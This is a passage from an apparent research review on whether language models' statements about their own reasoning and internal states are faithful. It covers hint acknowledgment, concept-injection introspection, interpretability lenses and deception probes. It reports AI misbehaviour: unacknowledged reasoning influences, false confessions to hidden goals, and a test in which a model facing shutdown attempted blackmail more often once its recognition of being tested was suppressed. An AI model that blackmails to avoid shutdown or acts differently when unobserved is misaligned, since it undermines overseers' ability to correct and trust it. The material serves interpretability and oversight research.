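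These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the judge found an acknowledgment in 53.9 per cent of cases, while a procedure that searched for keywords first found one in 97.3 per cent. Reasoning can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

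The final answers mention the hints much less often than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both places in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 answers. But the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so an answer may omit the hint because it gives no reasons. Such an answer would leave out information without giving a false account of the model's reasons. The cases with no mention in either place are better candidates for unsupported reasons, although a keyword search misses paraphrases.

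A model's stated reasons may have affected its answer even if it never mentions a hint it was given. For example, a model might consider option C on a chemistry question because of a hint, then find a chemical argument that leads it to choose C. To test the stated reasons, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this requirement as a path from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. If the model would reach the same answer from the prompt alone, the reasoning may be a rationalisation. Lanham and colleagues had earlier cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on answers varied widely by task.

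The cosine example would probably pass this test, because the model multiplied the 0.8 it had written by 5, and a different number should give a different answer. The 0.8 did lead to the answer, but the model had chosen it to fit the user's suggestion. Changing the suggestion exposed this, which changing the written reasoning would not have done.

### Reports of injected concepts

To check a model's statement about its own internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by creating the state. Lindsey built steering directions for 50 words in several Claude models by comparing each model's activations when asked to talk about one word with its activations when asked to talk about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added a direction to its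 activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. The model also reported detecting something before writing the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

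Post-training made a large difference. Base models reported injections so often when there were none that their reports were useless. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, also gave many false alarms.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state; it isn't enough for the state to make a certain word more likely. Concept injection tests the first three criteria directly but provides only indirect evidence for the fourth.

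Of these, grounding bears most directly on unsupported statements, and it is separate from accuracy. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that description, not because it examined its own architecture.

A report can also be only partly grounded in an internal state. In one successful trial, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment supports. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model more often claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason, much as P.S. did for the shovel. The claim of intention depended on an internal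 state, but the reason did not reflect the real cause, which was Lindsey's intervention.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected injections in up to 53.9 per cent of coherent trials, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9 per cent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whereas we would expect them to be related to the injected concept if the model had partial access to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then confabulate what it is.

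The control questions also show that an injection can readily produce false claims. At a setting where Qwen detected injections well, in 29 per cent of trials it also claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these errors, so the errors don't explain all of its reports at that setting. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

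A low false-alarm rate under one prompt may not hold under another. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process images as well as text. Google's Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept, without also claiming to see it, in 35 per cent of trials, and reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When a prompt asked instead for the first word that came to mind, the same injections led it to name the concept only 3.3 per cent of the time. None of the other models showed a comparable advantage. But with a reworded prompt, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93 per cent of pictures when nobody had injected anything. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" for a picture of an apple and "loyalty" for a picture of a dog.

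### Models that cannot tell whether anything changed

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights to report interventions on their own computation. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it processed an ordinary test question, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Sham trials used the same question with nothing altered. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports separated real interventions from shams with an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

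A result close to 0.5 could simply mean that an experiment was too small to find an effect. Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which works out how large an effect the data still allow:

largest plausible advantage = (AUC − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error.

At the 5 per cent level this comes to about 0.11 percentage points, far too little for anyone to use.

Ferrara also checked that the interventions were detectable inside the models and that the experiment could pick up a correct report of them. Linear probes at the altered layer detected the intervention with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral-7B, and probes a few layers later made no errors on 48 test cases. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara had trained to report one type of intervention answered correctly in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, although none of the directions used had appeared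 in its training.

The main result covers two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which produced all 11,216 pairs. The comparison across all eight models had only 508 pairs. Many answers were unreadable, and Ferrara dropped those pairs. The paper reports that counting unreadable answers as no evidence would shift the estimated sensitivity by 32 times its size and make it negative. The tight bound therefore depends on how Ferrara scored the trials.

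Ferrara locates the failure in the path from the internal state to the words. But in every readable trial Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, and a constant answer has an AUC of exactly 0.5 whatever happens inside the model. There may still have been a signal behind that answer, as there was when Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES on the logic test but its margin ranked the arguments well. The confidence Qwen2.5-7B attached to its answer separated real interventions from shams with an AUC of 0.647, so at least some of the signal reached the output. Lederman and Mahowald found stronger signs of a hidden signal in their larger models. When a model answered that there had been no injection despite one, the logit lens often showed the odds of yes against no at 10 to 1,000 times their normal level in the middle layers, before later layers lowered them.

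Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer, word for word, in the sham trials and the others. The answer was true only in the sham trials, so the true answers were no better grounded than the false ones. The model would have scored perfectly on a test that included only sham trials.

The difference from Lindsey's result may be due to the models, which were much smaller, or to the interventions, which did not correspond to a concept that a model could name.

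### What a correct report is about

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model that reliably says yes when someone has altered its activations may be detecting anything unusual. They added a third condition to the injection experiment, in which they manipulated the text of the prompt instead of the activations. Three open models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

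Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which researchers label sentences according to a model's activations along a chosen direction, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. A model can succeed at this without monitoring its activations. If the direction tracks, say, whether a sentence is cheerful, the model only has to judge the sentence. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the model. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the models scored closer to chance.

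Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires one internal process to take another as its input, and that behaviour alone can't establish this. They don't count a report as introspective just because it depends on an internal state, since all of a model's outputs do. For example, a model uses its own activations to label film reviews as positive or negative, but this isn't normally called introspection.

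A statement can have support without meeting that standard. If a model says "something is unusual here" because of an internal signal that responds to anything unusual, the signal supports the statement. The same signal can't fully support "Someone has injected a thought into my activations", which is a more specific claim. If the model then names "apple" as the subject of the thought because that is its default word, nothing supports that part. Researchers therefore need to check each claim in a model's report separately.

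### Confessions to goals that nobody trained

Statements about goals are harder to check because researchers can't yet inject a goal into a model as easily as the concept of bread, but they can ask a model about objectives it has no known reason to have. To prepare tests for lie detectors, researchers asked an unmodified copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B yes/no questions about hidden objectives. On three sets of questions, it falsely admitted to having hidden goals, being trained in concealment and gaming evaluations 17 to 27 per cent of the time.

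A confession is weak evidence of a hidden goal when models without one also confess. Suppose that an unmodified model confesses on 20 per cent of questions and a model with a real hidden goal confesses on 50 per cent. One confession then multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 50/20, or 2.5. If both models confess on 20 per cent, a confession does not change the odds. Repeating the question helps less than it appears to, because whatever produced the first false confession may also produce the next.

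The evidence that these confessions are false comes from the model's training history, not from a search of its activations. That history is good evidence that the model lacks a specific objective researchers invented for some other model. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks a broad tendency such as gaming evaluations, which ordinary training might encourage without anyone intending it.

### Why absence is hard to prove

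One successful probe is enough to show that information is decodable, but showing that it is absent would require ruling out every possible probe. As Harding's information condition implies, a probe's error sets only a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. For a yes/no property that is true half the time, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe that does no better than guessing has an error at least that large. Its failure therefore shows only that the activations carry at least 0 bits, which is always true. The probe may have failed because it read the wrong layer or token, had too few training examples, or could detect only linear encodings when the model uses a nonlinear one.

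A successful probe wouldn't confirm the explanation either, since a powerful probe could compute the carry from activations that encode only the digits. The explanation is supported only if the model also used the carry when it produced the sum.

No test can prove that a model has no internal state matching its statement, but researchers can make the claim much stronger. They can look for the state using methods that fail for different reasons, such as a linear probe, a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder and a trace of the computation. If these methods all examine the same layer, they may all miss the same thing.

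Researchers also need a positive control, a case in which the state is present and the same reader detects it. For the carry, they could let the model write out a long addition column by column and check that the reader detects the carry there. The square root of 0.64 was the positive control for the cosine. For goals, the control could be a model that researchers have trained to have one. Anthropic describes a version of Claude trained to exploit the biases of the models that score its answers. It tended not to reveal this goal, but the researchers found features related to it. If a similar search of an unmodified model found nothing, that would be some evidence that the model has no such goal.

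The best evidence comes from intervening on the internal state that the model's statement supposedly describes. Suppose researchers find a direction that encodes the carry when the model writes out additions step by step, and removing it causes mistakes in those additions. They then remove it while the model adds 36 and 59 in one step. If the model still answers 95 and still says that it carried the 1, neither the sum nor the explanation needed that direction. The researchers would still have to check whether another component had taken over its role.

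Researchers also have to intervene on the activations from when the model computed 95, because its explanation is about how it got that answer. While the model writes the explanation, it may well represent a carry because it is describing one.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation depends on a particular representation of a carry by removing that representation. If the explanation stayed the same, that would show it does not depend on the removed representation, but the model could still represent a carry in another way.

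### Confabulating, guessing, role-playing and lying

The same false sentence can come from quite different states. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar. When researchers activated features that usually signal a known answer, it said that he played chess. Anthropic found that this signal can also misfire without intervention, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, and calls the result confabulation. Because the statement is not about the model itself, it counts here as a guess presented as knowledge.

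| Kind of statement | What it requires inside the model | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Something other than the stated reason or state produced the behaviour, and the model does not represent its account as false. | Altering the real cause changes the behaviour but not the account. |
| Guess | The model lacks the information that would settle the question. | Answers vary between attempts or fall back on a default, such as "apple". |
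| Role-play | The model represents the statement as belonging to a character, story or game. | The statement changes when the user ends the game. |
| Lie | The model believes the statement is false and aims to mislead. | The model relies on the opposite belief in other tasks, and makes the false statement where it would serve an aim. |

Llama's false confessions could belong to any of the first three rows. The model may tend to say yes when it has no information, it may have taken the questions as a cue to play the secretive AI of science fiction, or it may have given a sincere-sounding account of itself with no basis. Asking whether it has impossible properties, such as hands, would show how much of the effect comes from a tendency to say yes. Telling it plainly that the questions are not part of a story would test for role-play. To call the confessions lies, we would need evidence of the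 belief and the aim described in the last row.

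## Interventions that separate reporting from other uses of a representation

A model that can't report some information correctly may still use it elsewhere. To test this, researchers can change the model's activations and see whether its reports and its other behaviour change together. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim that one can change without the other, in some cases in either direction (a double dissociation).

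Showing that reporting is separate from other uses of a representation requires two interventions and two measures. The first intervention must change reports more than the second does, and the second must change the other behaviour more than the first does. If each measure varies monotonically with the process behind it, no single process can explain both results, even if one intervention was stronger overall. When an intervention seems to have no effect, however, it may have been too weak to change a robust ability. Researchers should therefore use interventions of similar size, and also test random directions at that size, since almost any large disturbance will change some answers.

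### How the Jacobian lens reads unspoken content

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. They ask only whether some of a model's representations function as a workspace, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

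Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works out which words a model's activations tend to make it say, now or later in the text:

1. Choose a layer and a token. Calculate how a tiny change in each activation there would change each activation at the last layer, for that token and all later ones. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian.
2. Do this for many tokens in 1,000 prompts, and average the tables.
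3. To read a new set of activations, multiply it by the averaged table and apply the model's usual final scoring step.
4. Rank the words by their scores.

In symbols, if h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, J the averaged table and W the model's final scoring weights, then

scores = W · norm(J h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising one activation by 0.1 changes the eventual score for "spider" by +0.3 on one prompt, +0.1 on another and −0.1 on a third. The average is +0.1, or 1 for each unit of activation, so an activation of 2 adds about 2 to the lens's score for "spider" before rescaling. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context and keeps the general tendency to say the word. The logit lens is the same calculation without J, and it works less well in earlier layers.

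The lens can show content that the model never writes. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, but the model wrote only the sentence. In another case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. As the model read them, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model's reply didn't mention the results.

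These readings show only that the content is decodable. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one word's direction in the activations with another's. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that, like this one, needed an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

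The researchers also compared the lens directions with the rest of the activity that encodes the same concept. For 90 prompts, they built a probe direction for the middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when they held the lens part at its original values.

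Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the content that the lens picks out. It consists of combinations of a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token word, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Changing the directions the lens selects changes the model's reports, as expected, because the lens selects them by their effect on what the model says. The more informative results are that the same directions also affect unspoken reasoning, and that the model seems able to do some tasks without them.

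### Naming a language and writing in it

The clearest result comes from eight short passages whose language was evident but never stated. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at every token of the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" about as often in all these tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model used that representation.

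This is a single dissociation, since the intervention changed which language the model named but not which language it wrote in. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that makes the model continue in French while still correctly naming the passage's language as Spanish. Without that result, we can't rule out that writing in Spanish is simply harder to disrupt than naming it. The researchers changed the activations only at the question, so the passage still provided plenty of evidence of its language, and each Spanish word the model writes is another cue to continue in Spanish. Naming the language takes only one word and may have fewer such cues to support it.

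A second experiment used passages with lines of fixed width, where a model has to count characters to know when to start a new line. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reported length of one line from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. This is weaker evidence than the Spanish example because the lens showed no numbers while the model was just continuing the text, so there was little to swap.

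Gurnee and colleagues also describe a task that comes closer to a dissociation in both directions. The model needed lens directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept but not to name it, and it needed directions in later layers to name it. However, a model that can't name a concept won't mention it anyway, so not mentioning it after the later directions are removed would be weak evidence that avoidance doesn't depend on them.

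The best-controlled comparison involves attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that most strongly and faithfully pass on J-space content, and the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off equal numbers of random heads in the same layers caused no such fall. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. The fall in reporting therefore cannot be explained by the general damage that losing any heads would cause, but the reverse case is again missing.

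### Fluency without multi-step reasoning

If the J-space is a workspace, removing most of it should impair flexible reasoning but not routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

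Sonnet 4.5 was then tested on 14 tasks. It still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out, and copying an answer from a passage. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, trivia, decoding a simple cipher, and writing sonnets, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is another single dissociation, and task difficulty could explain much of it. The intact model's near-perfect score on two-step questions doesn't rule this out, since those questions may still be harder than judging sentiment. The results on arithmetic word problems also fit this explanation, because the ablation hurt performance far less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace the internal workspace, but writing them out also makes each step easier.

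Comparing the ablated Sonnet with Haiku could help to separate these explanations. If the ablated Sonnet does better than Haiku at multiple choice but worse at translation, its losses can't be a general drop in ability. But the comparison is between two networks, so it wouldn't show where the two abilities are located in either one.

The form of the answer could also explain which tasks survived the ablation. In all the tasks that survived, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the prompt, while all the tasks that suffered badly require words that the prompt doesn't contain. Trivia suffered even though Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere describe recalling a single fact as automatic, which favors this explanation. Their safeguard protects only the most likely next tokens, so the ablation may have removed words the model was preparing to use a little later. That would hurt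 a translation more than a choice between A and B, whether or not the task required reasoning.

A better test would give both kinds of task the same answer format and set their difficulty so that random damage affects them equally. It would also add a second ablation, of activity outside the J-space, that impairs grammar or sentiment judgments but leaves two-step reasoning intact.

### Removing the signs of a test

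In a third experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant who learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues suppressed 28 such words, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

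A single process can explain why one measure fell and the other rose. If recognising a test restrains a model from blackmail, weakening that recognition will reduce statements about tests and increase blackmail. These opposite changes don't establish a double dissociation, because the theorem requires both measures to increase with the underlying process, and blackmail would decrease with it. The experiment is evidence that recognising the test caused some of the good behaviour, but not that separate processes produce the statements and the behaviour.

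A stronger experiment would compare these runs with runs in which researchers suppressed 28 unrelated words. Words like "fake" and "hypothetical" are also useful for thinking about anything that isn't real, so suppressing them may have affected more than test recognition. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused to blackmail, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The case is also a limited example of unsaid content, because in 71 per cent of the original runs the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested.

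### What the commentators object to

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern version of workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark finding and list ways it differs from a human workspace (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

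In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response, called ignition, or fades away. Two neuroscientists who commented on the first draft thought it didn't show anything similar in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Capacity also seemed to differ, with about 25 active words in the model compared with the three or four items that human working memory holds. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found about six at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The commentators also point out that the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's activity and lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in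 the brain.

These objections concern how closely the model resembles a brain. Resemblance to a human workspace does not determine whether the J-space is the part of the model that handles reports. Testing whether reporting is separable from other uses would require the missing reverse interventions, which none of the objections address. The commentary also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model. Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

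### A reported colour and the conclusion drawn from it

A much smaller study does have two interventions. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models a coloured object and a sorting rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They then asked for either the object's colour or the person who gets it.

Steele and colleagues intervened using distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions, called a subspace, without changing the model's weights. They replaced the part of the activations that lies in this subspace with the same part from a different prompt. Training adjusts the subspace until this replacement makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The researchers trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient. The table shows how often replacing the activations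 in each subspace changed each answer.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The Qwen result is close to a textbook double dissociation. Steele and colleagues don't claim as much for Falcon3, because there the colour subspace also changed the recipient about half the time. The Falcon3 figures still satisfy the theorem, which requires the results to cross but doesn't require either intervention to be selective. Suppose that both answers depended only on how strongly an intervention disturbed one stored colour. The colour figures (1.00 against 0.29) would mean that the colour subspace disturbed it more than the recipient subspace did, but the recipient figures (0.49 against 1.00) would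 mean the opposite. The answers must therefore depend on at least two quantities.

Each figure comes from a single training run. The Qwen runs had 240 test items, so the sampling error in a rate is at most about 0.03, and the choice of items is unlikely to reverse differences of 0.71 and 0.51. However, another run could produce a different subspace. When Steele and colleagues repeated a related experiment with three random seeds, a one-dimensional subspace changed the answer in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. That variation is also much smaller than the Falcon3 differences, but it comes from another task.

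In that related experiment, replacing the activations along a random direction already changed the answer 58 per cent of the time in Qwen and 70 per cent in Falcon3. The sorting experiment needs its own random baseline, because without one it's hard to know whether Falcon3's 0.49 and 0.29 reflect shared information or just the disturbance that any replacement causes. The crossing doesn't depend on which explanation is right, but the claim that the colour subspace carries over to the recipient does.

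It's less clear what the two quantities are, because both measures are words the model produces. The experiment therefore separates two answers rather than an internal state from a report. Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 34 of Qwen's 36 layers, where the model may already be preparing its next word. A subspace there could control colour words without affecting names, and that would not tell us anything about reasoning. In Falcon3, they intervened at layer 13 of 22, and the colour subspace affected the recipient much more. If the clean separation in Qwen is partly due to the late layer, intervening in Qwen's middle layers should produce results more like Falcon3's.

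The recipient subspace might also encode only which of the two groups a colour belongs to. Changing the group would then change the recipient without specifying a new colour. The two uses of the colour would still differ, but this would be a smaller difference than a general split between reporting and reasoning. Using a rule that groups the colours differently would test this possibility.

Steele and colleagues also measured how closely the two subspaces align. The average cosine was 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3 (1 means the same directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). They treat these low values as further evidence of separation.

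### Detecting invented names and refusing to answer

An experiment on invented names shows that small cosines are poor evidence of separate functions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2-2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A linear probe separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but the model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time.

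Two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still detect the same thing. Researchers built two detection directions by different methods, and both separated invented from real names almost perfectly, even though the cosine between them was only 0.11, an angle of about 83 degrees.

Galeone and colleagues' main result is the cosine between a detection direction and a refusal direction, which was 0.12 in Gemma and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They built both directions from the model's final scoring weights. For detection, they averaged the weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "Paris". For refusal, they did the same with words such as "cannot" and words such as "Yes". They argue that the choice of words isn't responsible for the result, because it was similar across models.

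However, the two lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. Suppose that the weights for different words were perpendicular and equally long. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four, so each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4, or 0.05, with a plus sign for "I" and "The" and a minus sign for "It". The cosine would be

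0.05 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

This calculation is only a rough check, because real word weights aren't perpendicular. But its result is very close to the measured 0.12, even though it uses no information about what the model detects and would be the same for every model tested with these lists.

The claim of a double dissociation rests on comparing Gemma with Llama 3.2-1B. Gemma detected invented names but usually answered anyway. Llama refused all the questions about invented names, although its detection and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, as Gemma's were. Galeone and colleagues describe Llama's refusals as action that doesn't come from detection. Teuber's definition of a double dissociation instead requires a case in which action is normal and detection is impaired.

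| Case | Detects invented names | Refuses to answer about them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | Yes | Usually not |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Yes | Yes |
| The missing case | No | Yes |

Llama appears to detect invented names well. The gap between invented and real names along its detection direction was 12.5 times the gap along a random direction, compared with 6.9 times for Gemma. Llama also answered questions about real things, so information about which names were invented must have reached its answers somehow, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. The two models therefore show only a single dissociation, in Gemma, while both abilities work in Llama.

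The missing case may not be possible with these measures, because a model that refuses only when a name is invented has to distinguish invented names from real ones. A model that refuses every question would not need to detect invented names, but it would be right to refuse only by accident.

The refusal direction in Gemma comes from the final scoring weights, so a reading along it works much like a margin between refusing and answering. That reading separated invented from real names with an AUC of only about 0.7, so much of what the probe detected did not reach the margin. Part of the probe's success may come from how unusual the names look, though, because the size of a name's activations at the input, before any computation, was enough to classify 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

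Adding the first detection direction to Gemma's activations cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. Adding the second, which came from activations rather than word weights, made the model refuse less. Galeone and colleagues then rotated the first direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The rotation itself may not have helped, because in an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the refusal rate was 85 per cent without rotation and stayed between 80 and 90 per cent at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees.

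### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusal is also a case where both interventions have been made in the same model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Steering harmless requests along the first direction made models judge them harmful. Steering along the second made models refuse, but generally did not change their judgment that the requests were harmless. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

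This is good evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In each of these cases, refusal changes while the judgment stays the same. It is harder to change the judgment without changing refusal, because a model that comes to judge a request harmful will normally refuse it too. A single process could therefore explain the results if small increases in it affected refusal but only larger ones affected the judgment.

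To rule this out, it would be enough to show that steering along the refusal direction causes more refusals than steering along the harmfulness direction and changes fewer judgments, even if steering along either one affects both. The comparison requires measuring refusal rates and judgments on the same requests, at several steering strengths, with random directions as a baseline.

### Deception that can be read but not steered

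A direction that detects deception well may have little effect when researchers add it to the activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. They found the directions mainly by taking the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour, and by training a logistic regression probe.

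They measured the effects of steering in two ways. In the first, the model read a transcript and answered whether the assistant in it had been deceptive. The score is

effect = (steered − honest) ÷ (deceptive − honest),

where each term is the probability of YES minus the probability of NO. If honest transcripts average −0.8, deceptive ones +0.4 and steered honest ones −0.2, the effect is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. Steering has then moved the model's judgment halfway from honest to deceptive. In the second, the model wrote its own replies under steering, and another model rated them for deception from 1 to 10.

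For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the best detector on new kinds of data, while the difference of averages was usually better at steering the model's judgment. This reversed for sycophancy, where a difference of averages detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. But Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the best sycophancy detector, which read only the last token, so the reversal may not reflect the methods themselves.

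On one set of deceptive scenarios, the same direction detected deception with an AUC of 0.992 but had almost no effect on either measure. Even at the highest strength, it moved the model's judgment only about 5 per cent of the way from honest to deceptive. The deception ratings stayed within 1.4 points of the unsteered rating of 2.1 for all the directions tried. Steering did strongly change the judgment on the type of data used in training. So a direction can affect whether a model recognises deception in a transcript without making the model deceptive.

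In one sycophancy result, the model's judgments and its own behavior moved in opposite directions. Steering at moderate strength along the difference-of-averages direction lowered the model's judgment that a transcript was sycophantic by 0.92 on new data, but raised the sycophancy rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.42. No single process explains this if more sycophancy in the activations should raise both measures. However, the replies also became much less coherent, scoring 4.17 out of 10. The result comes from only 24 replies, and at twice the strength the judgment moved back in the other direction. It could be a side effect of pushing the model into an abnormal state.

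*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast between detecting deception and controlling it. Probes trained on deceptive answers from one of three model families detected deception in the other two with an average AUC of 0.933. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a deception direction to honest answers did not produce a plausible lie in any of eight cases, and subtracting it from lies did not restore the truth in any of eight.

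The results of such tests depend heavily on how the experimenter counts successes. Nyoma at first counted any answer without the correct word as a lie, and steering seemed to work in all eight cases. But the answers were nonsense, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. When Nyoma instead required a specific, plausible false answer, the count fell to zero. With only eight cases, though, a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent would still give no successes at least one time in 20.

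The detector may also have learned something other than deception. In the main comparison, a role-playing instruction told the models to lie, while the honest prompts were short, plain questions. A direction for "this is fiction" would also separate these two sets of prompts, and adding it might well produce answers like "Snowfall". Detection carried over to a bluffing game with different wording, with an average AUC of 0.821. But when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the deceptive ones, the AUC for a probe transferred from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe almost always ranked honest and deceptive examples in the wrong order.

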